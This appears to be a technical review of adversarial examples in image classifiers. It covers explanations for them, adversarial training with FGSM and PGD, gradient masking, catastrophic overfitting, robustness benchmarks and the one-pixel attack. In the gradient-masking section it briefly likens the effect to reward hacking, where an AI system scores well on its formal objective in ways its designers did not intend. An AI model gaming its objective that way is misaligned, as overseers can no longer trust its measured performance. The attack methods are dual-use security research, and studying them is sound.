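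Barati and colleagues proposed a cause that needs neither linearity nor many dimensions. They argued that a network's average error can shrink much faster during training than its worst error. In one example, they fitted curves to just two labelled points, one at 0 and the other at 1. One family of polynomials gave a curve that rose steadily from the first class to the second. The Chebyshev polynomials also fitted both points, but their curve swung back and forth between them and gave wrong answers in some regions. The example shows that strongly nonlinear models can have adversarial examples too. Barati and colleagues concede, however, that their explanation does not account for why adversarial examples transfer between different kinds of network.

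### Proofs for networks with random weights

The best theoretical support for the linear explanation comes from networks that nobody has trained. Bubeck and colleagues studied a network with d inputs and k hidden units,

f(x) = (1/√k) · [a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + aₖψ(wₖ·x)],

where the sign of f(x) is the answer. Each aᵢ is +1 or −1 at random, the weights wᵢ come from a normal distribution, and ψ is either a ReLU or a smooth function. The input x is fixed and has length √d. The proof has four steps:

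1. The k terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so f(x) is about 1 in size, however wide the network is.
2. The gradient also has a length of about 1, however many inputs there are.
3. The gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √d. The function may be complicated across the whole space, but it is almost linear within this range.
4. A step of roughly constant length along the gradient, or directly against it, therefore changes the sign of f(x). Compared with the length of the input, the step is only about 1/√d.

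For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388, so the perturbation would be a fraction of a percent of the input's length, multiplied by a constant that does not depend on image size. Bubeck and colleagues also ran experiments on random networks. In networks with one hidden layer and more than 50 inputs and 50 hidden units, a single gradient step changed the answer for all 10,000 samples. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way once they were large enough.

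Step 3 is harder to prove for ReLUs, because the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches. Bubeck and colleagues showed that only a small share of the units switch over a short distance, so the jumps hardly affect the total. Their proof requires the hidden layer to be somewhat wider than the input, though not exponentially wide. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to any fixed number of layers, as long as no layer is extremely narrow compared with the widest. Such a network can have a huge number of linear pieces and still be nearly linear, so counting the pieces doesn't show how close to linear it is.

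Montanari and Wu's proof, which requires no upper limit on width, must account for the gradient depending on the same random weights as the network's output. They split the weights into a part that acts on the image x and a part at right angles to x. The first part alone determines which units are active in the first layer. The second part is still random once the first is known, so they could directly calculate the distribution of the output after the step.

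All of these proofs assume independent random weights and fully connected layers. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) addresses the same question for convolutional networks, which researchers more often use for images. Bartlett and colleagues proved that a random ReLU network whose depth grows as a power of the number of inputs computes an almost constant function, and so has no adversarial examples. They left open whether trained networks stay close to linear.

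That gap matters because a random network has learned nothing. Its weights are unrelated to the image, so its score is small compared with the effect a matching perturbation can have. Tanay and Griffin's objection about image size fails in this case. Training makes the weights match real images better and could, in principle, remove the weakness. Montanari and Wu cite a result by Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir that trained two-layer networks remain vulnerable if they classify all their training images correctly and the number of those images is at most about √d, where d is the number of inputs. For MNIST, which has 784 inputs, that is 28 images, far fewer than anyone uses in practice.

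### Non-robust features

Neither linearity nor tilting explains why training would lead a network to rely on faint patterns. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) suggested that networks rely on these patterns because they are useful for classification. They called a pattern a non-robust feature if it helps predict the correct label on ordinary images but stops helping under a small adversarial perturbation.

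Their best-known experiment trains a network on images that all seem to have the wrong label:

1. Take a photograph of a dog and a classifier that someone has already trained.
2. Perturb the photograph slightly until the classifier answers "cat". To a person it still shows a dog.
3. Label the result "cat", and repeat this with many images and classes.
4. Train a new network on these images and labels only.
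5. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

The new network still learned to recognise ordinary images. The visible dog could not have taught it anything about cats, so it must have learned from the perturbation. The perturbation therefore contained patterns that also appear in real photographs of cats, though people do not notice them. Li and colleagues note that the training also works with images that start as random noise. According to Barati and colleagues, Ilyas and colleagues also trained networks on images with the non-robust features removed, and these networks were harder to fool but less accurate.

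An invented example shows how a useful pattern can be so fragile. Suppose that each of 10,000 pixels is on average 0.02 above zero in class A and 0.02 below zero in class B, with random variation of standard deviation 1. A single pixel is almost useless for telling the classes apart. But the sum of all the pixels averages 200 for class A and −200 for class B, with a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that uses the sign of the sum is right 97.7% of the time. If an attacker lowers every pixel of a class A image by 0.04, which is 1/25 of a pixel's standard deviation, the average sum moves from 200 to −200 and the classifier is right only 2.3% of the time.

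The classifier in this example is linear, and the attack on it is the one from the linear argument. Montanari and Wu make the more general point that non-robust features are compatible with near-linearity. Ilyas and colleagues gave a different reason for the weakness. Tanay and Griffin had blamed overfitting, but the thousands of faint, reliable patterns that a network uses are real features of its data. This would also explain why the SVM with rescaled pixels was both accurate and easy to fool. It explains transfer better too, since two networks with different designs can learn the same useful patterns from similar images.

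The experiment shows that adversarial perturbations can contain useful patterns, but not that they always do. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples, which it calls "adversarial bugs", neither add nor remove non-robust features. Such examples would help to explain why a network trained on images without non-robust features is less robust in practice than one trained on attacked images (adversarial training). If non-robust features were the whole cause, the first network should be as robust as the second.

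### Superposition

Superposition, a more recent explanation, concerns how a network stores the features it has learned. A layer with 20 units can fit only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most images, the layer can store many more than 20 features by letting their directions overlap slightly. Because of this overlap, activating one feature also activates the others a little. The network can learn to ignore this interference when it is small, as it normally is.

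An attacker can add up many small overlaps between features. Suppose 200 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, and the attacker activates each of them by 0.1. Each contributes only 0.005 to the target, but together they contribute 1. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear argument, with features in place of pixels.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea on toy networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Such networks store more features when the features are rarer. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks, varying how rare the features were, and attacked each with a perturbation a tenth as long as the input. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. The main exception was a dip in vulnerability when the networks stored features in pairs pointing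 in opposite directions.

They then reversed the experiment by adversarially training the toy networks. The trained networks stored fewer features per unit than the ordinary networks they were compared with, and their features overlapped about half as much on average. So in the toy networks, changing either superposition or robustness changed the other.

Gorton and Lewis could test only the second direction on a real ImageNet network, ResNet18, because nobody has a way to control superposition in such a network. They also couldn't measure superposition directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a network's internal activity from a small number of features in a large dictionary. The autoencoders did this better for versions of ResNet18 that had undergone stronger adversarial training. Gorton and Lewis read this as a sign of less superposition, though the activity could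 be simpler for some other reason.

They also counted how many dictionary features were active in ResNet18 for different kinds of images. In its last stage, ordinary images activated 126 features on average, while images attacked with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps within a fixed cap, activated 351. This fits the idea that attackers exploit many overlapping features at once. FGSM images activated only 128 in the last stage, though they activated more than ordinary images in the early layers (46 against 36 in the first). The evidence for superposition is therefore much weaker for FGSM, which takes a single step, than for PGD.

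*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reported similar results in toy models and in vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier. The way features overlapped helped predict which attacks would transfer and which classes were easiest to attack. The paper concludes that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but has not been shown to be necessary for it.

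Gorton and Lewis did not explain why adversarial training reduces superposition. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposed that it makes networks drop their non-robust features, which leaves fewer to store. Elimadi tested this in the same kind of toy network, with 30 strong features standing for robust ones and 70 weak features standing for non-robust ones. At all four levels of rarity tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At two of those levels, the normally trained network dropped none.

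This would connect the two theories, but the design made the result likely. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the attacker's budget was a tenth of the average input length. When features are active 10% of the time, that budget is about five times the value of an active weak feature. An attack could therefore overwhelm any of the 70 weak features, so keeping them would have helped the network little. Ilyas and colleagues also defined non-robust features by how well they predict labels, but the toy network only reconstructs its input. Elimadi acknowledges that the setup is only an approximation and that the idea still needs to be tested in real networks.

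### Which parts of the linear explanation hold up

High dimension still matters, but it does not guarantee adversarial examples by itself. Montanari and Wu describe proofs that do not involve linearity. These proofs show that if images are spread over a sphere with very many dimensions, almost every image lies close to any boundary that divides the sphere into two sizeable parts. Real images are not spread out like this. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that each class occupies a small region, so the proofs do not explain how resolution affected their networks. Higher resolution also made it relatively easier to force a particular wrong answer. On their vegetable-seed pictures, this took on average 3.8 times the mean squared change needed for any wrong answer at 64 by 64 pixels, but 2.25 times at 400 by 400.

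The idea that many small changes can add up is the part of the linear explanation that has held up best. It applies to pixels in a linear model, faint patterns that predict a label, and overlapping features inside a network. It does not cover every attack, which is why "One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks" questioned the linear explanation.

It is also still true that adversarial examples can be found with little computation, which several of the rival theories don't explain. The proofs about spheres show that an adversarial example is nearby, but not that it can be found quickly. The proofs for random networks show that it can, and FGSM's success on trained networks shows that the gradient often remains useful after training.

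The claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear has held up worst. Goodfellow and colleagues expected robust networks to need a more nonlinear design. Sotoudeh and Thakur found instead that networks trained to resist attacks were more linear, with up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance than ordinary networks. A linear response is harmless if its slope is gentle, because a small change to the image then causes only a small change in the score. Training can make the slope gentler without making the network less linear.

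## Training on one-step attacks and the discovery of false robustness

If one gradient step is enough to fool a network, an obvious defence is to train the network on images altered by such a step. This method is called adversarial training, and FGSM made it fast enough to be practical. The first results, in 2014, looked very good. Over the next three years, researchers found that a large network trained this way could do well against FGSM but remain almost as easy to fool with other attacks as before.

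### The 2014 results

Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on the ordinary image and the loss on its FGSM version:

½ · J(x) + ½ · J(x + ε · sign(∇J(x))).

They recomputed the attack throughout training, so that it always targeted the network's current weights.

For a linear model, this training works as intended because FGSM finds the worst perturbation within the cap. If the model still classifies an image correctly after FGSM, it will do so under every allowed perturbation. For a deep network, a correct answer after FGSM is much weaker evidence, because FGSM can miss the worst perturbation.

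The main experiment used a maxout network on MNIST with ε = 0.25. Adversarial training cut the error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images with random noise added, also capped at 0.25 per pixel. The error under FGSM was still 86.2% when the noise randomly raised or lowered every pixel by exactly 0.25, and 90.4% when it moved each pixel by a random amount up to 0.25. The improvement therefore came from training on changes in the direction FGSM computes, rather than on altered images in general.

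Adversarial training also lowered the error rate on unaltered digits, from 0.94% to 0.84% in one network and from 1.14% to an average of 0.782% over five runs in a larger one. The best earlier result was 0.79%, which is not statistically different from 0.782%.

The adversarially trained network had an error rate of 19.6% on adversarial examples made for the original network, slightly higher than its 17.9% on examples made for itself. This looks odd in hindsight, because an attack should normally be less effective when it is made for a different network.

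### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied adversarial training to Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier. When they trained and tested it with FGSM, it classified 86 to 89% of the attacked images correctly but only 76.6% of the ordinary ones, so the attack was making the images easier for the model to classify.

They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the perturbation depends on the label, and a single step produces a pattern simple enough for the network to recognise. With the logistic regression model for 3s and 7s, for example, FGSM adds one pattern to every 3 and its reverse to every 7, so a classifier could find the right answer from the pattern alone.

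Label leaking disappeared when Kurakin and colleagues computed the step without the correct label, for example by moving the image towards the class the network considered least likely. It also disappeared with attacks that take many steps, probably because their perturbations are more varied. When they tested the 2014 MNIST network, they found label leaking on at most 79 of 10,000 test images, so it explains very little of the 2014 improvement.

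Preventing label leaking did not make the ImageNet network robust. After training on one-step attacks towards the least likely class, it classified 73.9% of images correctly under the same attack, with each pixel value changed by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. An ordinary network classified 29.5% correctly. Under a many-step version of the attack with the same limit, the trained network classified only 1.5% correctly and the ordinary network 0.7%.

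Kurakin and colleagues still thought this training offered some protection. They had found that many-step attacks transfer poorly between networks, so a black-box attacker would probably have to use one-step attacks, which the trained network seemed to resist.

### Gradient masking

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that the network did not resist one-step attacks either. The researchers attacked it and an ordinary Inception v3 on 10,000 test images, changing each pixel by at most 16/256.

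| Attack | Error of ordinary network | Error of adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| A random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| One gradient step computed on another network, Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |

Adding a random step to the attack, which requires no knowledge of the network, raised the trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. The random step raised the error more than an extra gradient step did, so the gradient at the original image was a worse guide than a random direction. The transferred attack also caused more errors than the white-box attack, as it had by a small margin in 2014.

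In gradient masking, a network looks robust because its gradients no longer point towards its real weaknesses. In a made-up example, the input is a single value, 0.5, which an attacker may move anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The loss starts at 0.10. As the value increases, the loss rises to 0.11 and stays there. As the value decreases, the loss dips to 0.09 at 0.49 and then climbs to 3 at 0.4. FGSM follows the slope at 0.5, so it moves the value to 0.6, where the loss is only 0.11. If the attack first takes a random step that lands below 0.49, the slope there leads it to 0.4, where the loss is 3.

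Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that one-step training has two very different kinds of solution. In one, every image within the cap has a low loss, and the network is robust. In the other,

J(x + FGSM step) is close to 0, but the maximum of J(x + δ) over all allowed δ is large.

Both solutions score equally well on the training objective. Tramèr and colleagues compared the second solution to reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its formal objective by doing something its designers did not intend.

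Their measurements suggest that the ImageNet network had learned the second kind of solution, which weakens any one-step attack computed from the network's gradients, rather than simply memorising how to answer one attack. On the ordinary network, one step reached about 19% of the loss that a many-step attack reached, but on the adversarially trained network it reached only 7%. The adversarially trained network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's, but they pointed in directions unhelpful to an attacker. Adversarial examples computed on it were also weaker against other networks. Against Inception v4, they caused an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for examples computed on the ordinary network.

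The remedy was to take some of the training attacks from other networks whose weights stayed fixed, because the network in training cannot weaken those attacks. For Inception v3, this reduced the worst error under transferred attacks from 40.8% to about 34%. It did not help against white-box attacks that took many steps or began with a random step.

### Training against many steps

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down what adversarial training should achieve:

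min over θ of { average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ] },

where θ stands for the network's weights and δ for any perturbation with an ℓ∞ size of at most ε. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the defender's.

This formula also shows why one-step training can fail. FGSM may find a loss far below the inner maximum, so training can lower that loss while leaving the true maximum unchanged. The defender needs an attack that keeps finding losses close to the maximum as the network changes.

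They chose PGD, the many-step attack. It starts at a random point within ε of the original image and takes small signed gradient steps. Whenever a step moves a pixel further than ε from its original value, the attack brings the pixel back to that limit. On CIFAR-10, they trained with seven steps of size 2 and an ε of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

PGD can also get stuck below the maximum loss, so Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would do much better, though a rare, isolated perturbation with a higher loss might still exist.

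The table compares their networks with the one that Kurakin and colleagues trained on one-step attacks.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under one step | Accuracy under many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, one-step training (Kurakin and colleagues) | 77.6% | 73.9% | 1.5% |
| MNIST, PGD training, ε = 0.3 (Mądry and colleagues) | 98.8% | 95.6% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training, ε = 8/255 (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

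The datasets and caps differ between rows, so the useful comparison is within each row. For the first network, accuracy is 72 points lower under many steps than under one, but for the other two it is only 6 and 10 points lower.

A network that reached 95.2% accuracy on ordinary images after normal training reached only 87.3% after PGD training. Small networks sometimes learned nothing under PGD training and gave the same answer for every image. Running the attack during training also multiplies the computation, and the CIFAR-10 network took about 80 hours to train.

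### One-step training returns

Wong, Rice and Kolter found in *Fast is better than free* (2020) that one-step training could work after all with a small change. They started each attack at a random point within the cap, took one gradient step of 1.25ε, and cut back any change that exceeded the cap. They tested the resulting CIFAR-10 networks with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts, at ε = 8/255.

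| Training attack | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 1.25ε | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 2ε | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

A shorter run reached 45% in six minutes. Part of the speed came from general improvements in training, which the PGD network in the table also used. Wong and colleagues called their method as effective as PGD training. That is true when it is compared with the earlier published PGD results, but the faster PGD network in the table was 4.6 points more robust.

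They also checked small MNIST networks with an exact solver, which can prove that no perturbation within the cap changes the network's answer. At ε = 0.1, the solver verified 96.8% of the test images for the network trained on one-step attacks and 96.7% for the one trained with PGD. Such proofs are much stronger evidence of robustness than resisting an attack, but the solver was too slow for larger networks or for a cap of 0.3.

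The two zeros in the table result from what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. The network becomes fairly robust at first, and then its accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero, even on the training images. They could detect this drop by running a five-step PGD attack on a single batch. When they stopped training in time, the network whose training attacks started from the original images had 38.86% accuracy under PGD, but its ordinary accuracy was only 71.14%.

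### What happens in the collapse

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) found that around the 23rd pass through the CIFAR-10 training data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM.

To see what had changed, they measured how well the gradient at an image agrees with the gradient at a random point nearby:

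gradient alignment = average of cos(∇J(x), ∇J(x + η)),

where η is random noise within the cap. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, as they do when the loss is linear, and 0 if they are at right angles. During the collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05. The network had become extremely nonlinear close to each image, and FGSM stopped working because its one gradient described almost nothing beyond the starting point.

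This helps explain why one-step training works at first. Their network started out close to linear, with an alignment of 0.85, as the proofs for random networks would suggest. The finding also complicates the 2014 hope that more nonlinear networks would resist attack, because here the nonlinearity protected the network only from FGSM.

Even a network with a single convolutional layer and four filters can collapse. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained one, one of its filters turned into an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise. Setting that filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not trace the collapse to individual filters in deep networks.

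Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues had suggested that it makes the training attacks more varied. But a network trained on PGD attacks that moved every pixel by exactly ε, which removes most of that variety, was as robust as one trained with ordinary PGD (50.6% against 50.5%). A random start also makes the average perturbation shorter, and the loss is closer to linear over short distances. Plain FGSM with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 did almost as well as FGSM with a random start (45.35% against 45.60%) when they stopped training both before any collapse. The random start only delays the problem, and training with it at ε = 10/255 still led to 0% accuracy under PGD.

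Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network every 25 batches and found that the main drop in robustness took only 75 batches. Across the 100 batches around a collapse, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while ordinary accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also tested weights between those of a robust version of the network and a collapsed one. Along that path, the network lost 69 to 77% of its robustness, but training could not correct the drift because the training loss changed by at most 7.5%.

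Other explanations concern what the network learns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed network had almost completely forgotten features shared between classes, though this may be a result of the collapse rather than its cause. In an explanation similar to label leaking, *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the one-step perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that determines the network's answer whatever else the image contains.

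### Remedies up to 2026

Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss. This method, GradAlign, prevented the collapse even at a cap of 32/255, but made FGSM training about three times slower. Other researchers have tried more random noise, step sizes that adapt during training, starting points taken from earlier attacks, and penalties on the difference between a network's outputs for ordinary and attacked images.

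In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty methods on the same network and data. They tested robustness with AutoAttack, a standard set of white-box and black-box attacks that needs no tuning. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 33 minutes |
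| FGSM with a random start | 43.1% | 32 minutes |
| N-FGSM (more noise before the step) | 47.8% | 32 minutes |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 94 minutes |
| FGSM-PGI (starts from earlier perturbations) | 49.9% | 44 minutes |
| NuAT (penalises differences in output) | 50.1% | 49 minutes |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 117 minutes |

Plain FGSM training doesn't fall to zero accuracy here because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best against PGD during training. The best one-step methods now nearly match PGD training in less than half the time, but they are less dependable on other data. On CIFAR-100, NuAT reached only 14.4%, compared with 26.9% for PGD training.

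Pan's remedy keeps a running average of the weights, which drifts much more slowly than the weights do. When accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 points below its best value, the method resets the network to this average. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset and none did with it, and mean accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%. Because there were only four runs, Pan calculates that the true rate of collapse with the reset could still be as high as 53%. The reset also fails for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too.

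### What disagreement between attacks reveals

A weak attack can make a broken defence look effective. Mądry and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which an earlier paper reported 70% accuracy on MNIST under FGSM with ε = 0.7. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same plain grey. No classifier could get 70% of those right, so the attack must have failed.

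Attacks with more than one step can also miss a failure. In Pan's experiments, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% during the collapse, while a ten-step attack was defeating the network. Even ten steps can be too few. In Pan and Yao's comparison, the ELLE method averaged 50.7% under ten-step PGD but 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points between runs. The AutoAttack figures fit two runs near 47% and one near 3%.

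Comparing attacks can also help find the fault. A one-step attack normally does somewhat less damage than a multi-step attack, since more steps usually find a higher loss. But if FGSM makes images easier to classify, the perturbation is probably leaking the label. If a random step or a transferred attack does more damage than a step along the network's own gradient, the gradient is misleading. Measuring such gaps led Tramèr and colleagues to gradient masking, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion to the loss of local linearity. Although FGSM was a poor test of robustness, a stronger attack alone would not have revealed these problems.

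Many defences that did not use FGSM training had the same problem. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise unusable. The problem has continued since then. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that two existing tests for gradient masking would have exposed the flaw in a new defence before anyone relied on its reported robustness.

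### ℓ∞ robustness on CIFAR-10 now

The RobustBench leaderboard ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack or any stronger known attack. For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ cap of 8/255, a network published in 2024 holds first place, with 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% on ordinary images. The second entry scores higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but an attack adapted to its design lowers that to 73.10%. The leaderboard's organisers invite such attacks because a defence can overfit to a standard test.

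The leading score is well above the 45.8% of 2017, even though AutoAttack is a harder test than the PGD attack used then. Much of the gain comes from scale, as the top network is far larger than those in the fast-training comparison and learned from an extra 300 million synthetic images. Pan and Yao argue that such differences make it hard to tell whether a new training method is better, and that so much synthetic data may blur the line between training and test images. The best methods in their comparison still score only about 50% with a modest network and no extra data.

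Robust networks also remain less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared them with normally trained networks of the same design and found gaps of 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Larger-scale training may not close the remaining gap in robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites experiments in which accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, partly because people also misclassify some of the attacked images.

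## The one-pixel attack

The ℓ∞ scores on RobustBench measure robustness to an attacker who may change every value in an image a little. They don't cover an attacker who may change only one pixel but can give it any colour. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, studied this extreme case of an ℓ0 limit, which caps the number of pixels changed, and found that recolouring one pixel often changed a network's answer. The result became famous, but its best-known success rate comes from an unusual set of images, and the attack reveals less about why networks fail than FGSM did.

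### How the search works

A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, and each can take about 16.8 million colours, so there are some 17 billion one-pixel changes to choose from. Su and colleagues searched them with differential evolution, a method that improves a group of candidate solutions by combining them. Each candidate is a list of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. The search works as follows:

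1. Generate 400 candidates with random positions and colours.
2. For each candidate, make a challenger from three randomly chosen candidates a, b and c, using the formula a + 0.5 · (b − c). If their horizontal positions are 10, 20 and 14, the challenger's is 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 13.
3. Apply each challenger to the image and read the network's output probabilities.
4. Keep the challenger if it does better than the candidate it competes with, and otherwise keep the old candidate.
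5. Repeat from step 2 for up to 100 rounds.

The paper prints a plus sign between b and c, but a follow-up by the same researchers describes that term as a difference. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, the search favored candidates that gave a chosen wrong class a higher probability. It ran once for each of the nine wrong classes, and the attack counted as a success if any run worked. On ImageNet, the search instead lowered the probability of the correct class.

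This is a black-box attack, so it also works on networks without usable gradients. It is simple to code but takes far more computation than FGSM. On CIFAR-10, a successful attack took an average of 12,400 to 20,000 evaluations, depending on the network. For comparison, trying the eight most extreme colours (each channel at its minimum or maximum) on every pixel would take 8,192 evaluations.

### Earlier few-pixel attacks

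Researchers had already fooled networks by changing a small share of the pixels. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) introduced adversarial saliency maps, which rank the input values an attacker should change, using the slope of each output with respect to each input value. Computing these slopes requires white-box access. In an example that Su and colleagues reproduce, the method changed about 4% of the pixels, and the changes were easy to see.

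Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, had tested single-pixel changes. They picked random pixels in correctly classified images and replaced each pixel's values with a number of fixed size. At the largest size, almost 80% of these single-pixel changes to CIFAR-10 images changed the network's answer. But that size was far outside the range of real pixel values, so no image file could contain such a pixel. For values within the range, they used a greedy search that changed about 30 pixels per CIFAR-10 image and succeeded on about 98% of images.

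This earlier work did have quantitative results for one-pixel changes, contrary to what Su and colleagues write, but those results depended on impossible pixel values. Su and colleagues' new contribution was to search for a single pixel with a real colour.

### Success rates

Most of the original tests used a version of CIFAR-10 from Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. This version's 300,000 test images include rotated, clipped and blurred copies, and copies with a few bad pixels. Su and colleagues attacked 500 of the 300,000 images on each of three convolutional networks, and later ran the attack on the original CIFAR-10 test set.

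| Test | All-convolutional network | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle images, one-pixel search | 68.7% | 72.9% | 63.5% |
| Kaggle images, random pixels and colours | 49.7% | 41.7% | 15.6% |
| Original images, one-pixel search | 22.6% | 35.2% | 31.4% |

The Kaggle test included images that the networks already misclassified, and it seems to have treated the network's answer as the correct one. Such images probably lie close to a decision boundary, so a small change can easily move them across it. The later test used only images that the networks classified correctly, and the attack's average success rate fell from 68.4% to 29.7%. Su and colleagues suggest that the networks were harder to fool because they were more accurate and more confident on cleaner images. They had also made small changes to two of the networks, which may have contributed to the drop.

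The higher figure comes from the paper's summary. Akhtar and Mian quote an even higher one from an early version, 70.97% with an average confidence of 97.47%. The revised summary gives a confidence of 73.22%. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (Shamir, Safran and colleagues, 2019) cites the attack as evidence that changing one pixel can change a network's classification of most images in the CIFAR-10 test set. The one-pixel paper makes a similar claim about "most of the natural images" in a table caption, though the table lists success rates of 35.2% and 31.4%.

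On ImageNet, the attack fooled AlexNet, a network from 2012, on 16.04% of 150 images, with an average confidence of only 22.91% in the wrong class. The images had about 50 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images, but the search ran for the same number of rounds, so a longer search might have succeeded more often.

The changed pixel is also sometimes noticeable. On the CIFAR-10 networks, the attack changed its colour by an average of 123 to 145 units per channel, on a scale of 0 to 255. In a follow-up paper, *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2018) concede that the change can be hard to hide when it is confined to one pixel.

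### What random pixels show

The paper's most useful control was a random search over pixels and colours. It fooled two of the three networks on more than 40% of the images, whereas random noise in the 2013 experiments was far less effective than a chosen perturbation. Su and colleagues conclude that vulnerable pixels are quite common in those two networks. On the third network, VGG16, the evolutionary search succeeded about four times as often as random search, so the choice of pixel and colour mattered much more there.

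Estimating how common such pixels are requires knowing how many random changes the researchers tried, and the paper gives two different numbers. It describes 100 random changes per image but also reports that both methods used 80,000 evaluations. If one random change in a hundred works on an image, 100 tries have a 63% chance of finding one that does. With 80,000 tries, the chance is the same even if only one change in 80,000 works. Without the correct number, we can't tell from the control whether vulnerable pixels are common or very rare.

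### Does one pixel refute the linear explanation?

Changing one pixel can also fool a network, so Su and colleagues argue that small changes to many values may not be needed to explain why networks are so sensitive. A simple calculation shows how far this result challenges the linear explanation.

Take a linear model of a 32 by 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, and let m be the average size of its weights. If an attacker moves every value by 8 in the most harmful direction, the score changes by

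8 × 3,072 × m = 24,576m.

One pixel that moves by 133 in each of its three channels, the average for Network in Network, changes the score by only

133 × 3 × m = 399m,

if its weights are average. The first change has about 62 times the effect of the second. To match it, the single pixel would need weights about 62 times the average. The attack could also work on an image that lies unusually close to the boundary. A combination would do as well, such as a pixel with eight times the average weight in an image that is eight times closer to the boundary than one that the larger change can only just fool.

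A linear model can therefore have one-pixel adversarial examples for some images, especially if the attacker can choose the most sensitive pixel. It should have many more when the attacker can change every pixel. The paper's comparison fits this. FGSM, which changed all 1,024 pixels, fooled Network in Network on 93.67% of images and VGG16 on 90.93%, while the one-pixel attack fooled them on 35.20% and 31.40%.

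The argument also depends on what counts as a small change. Changing one pixel by 133 in each color channel is a very small change in ℓ0, but its ℓ∞ size is about 17 times that of changing every value in the image by 8. Its ℓ2 size is about 230, roughly half the 443 for changing every value by 8. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted to explain why a network fails when no value changes by much, but the one-pixel attack changes its pixel by a large amount.

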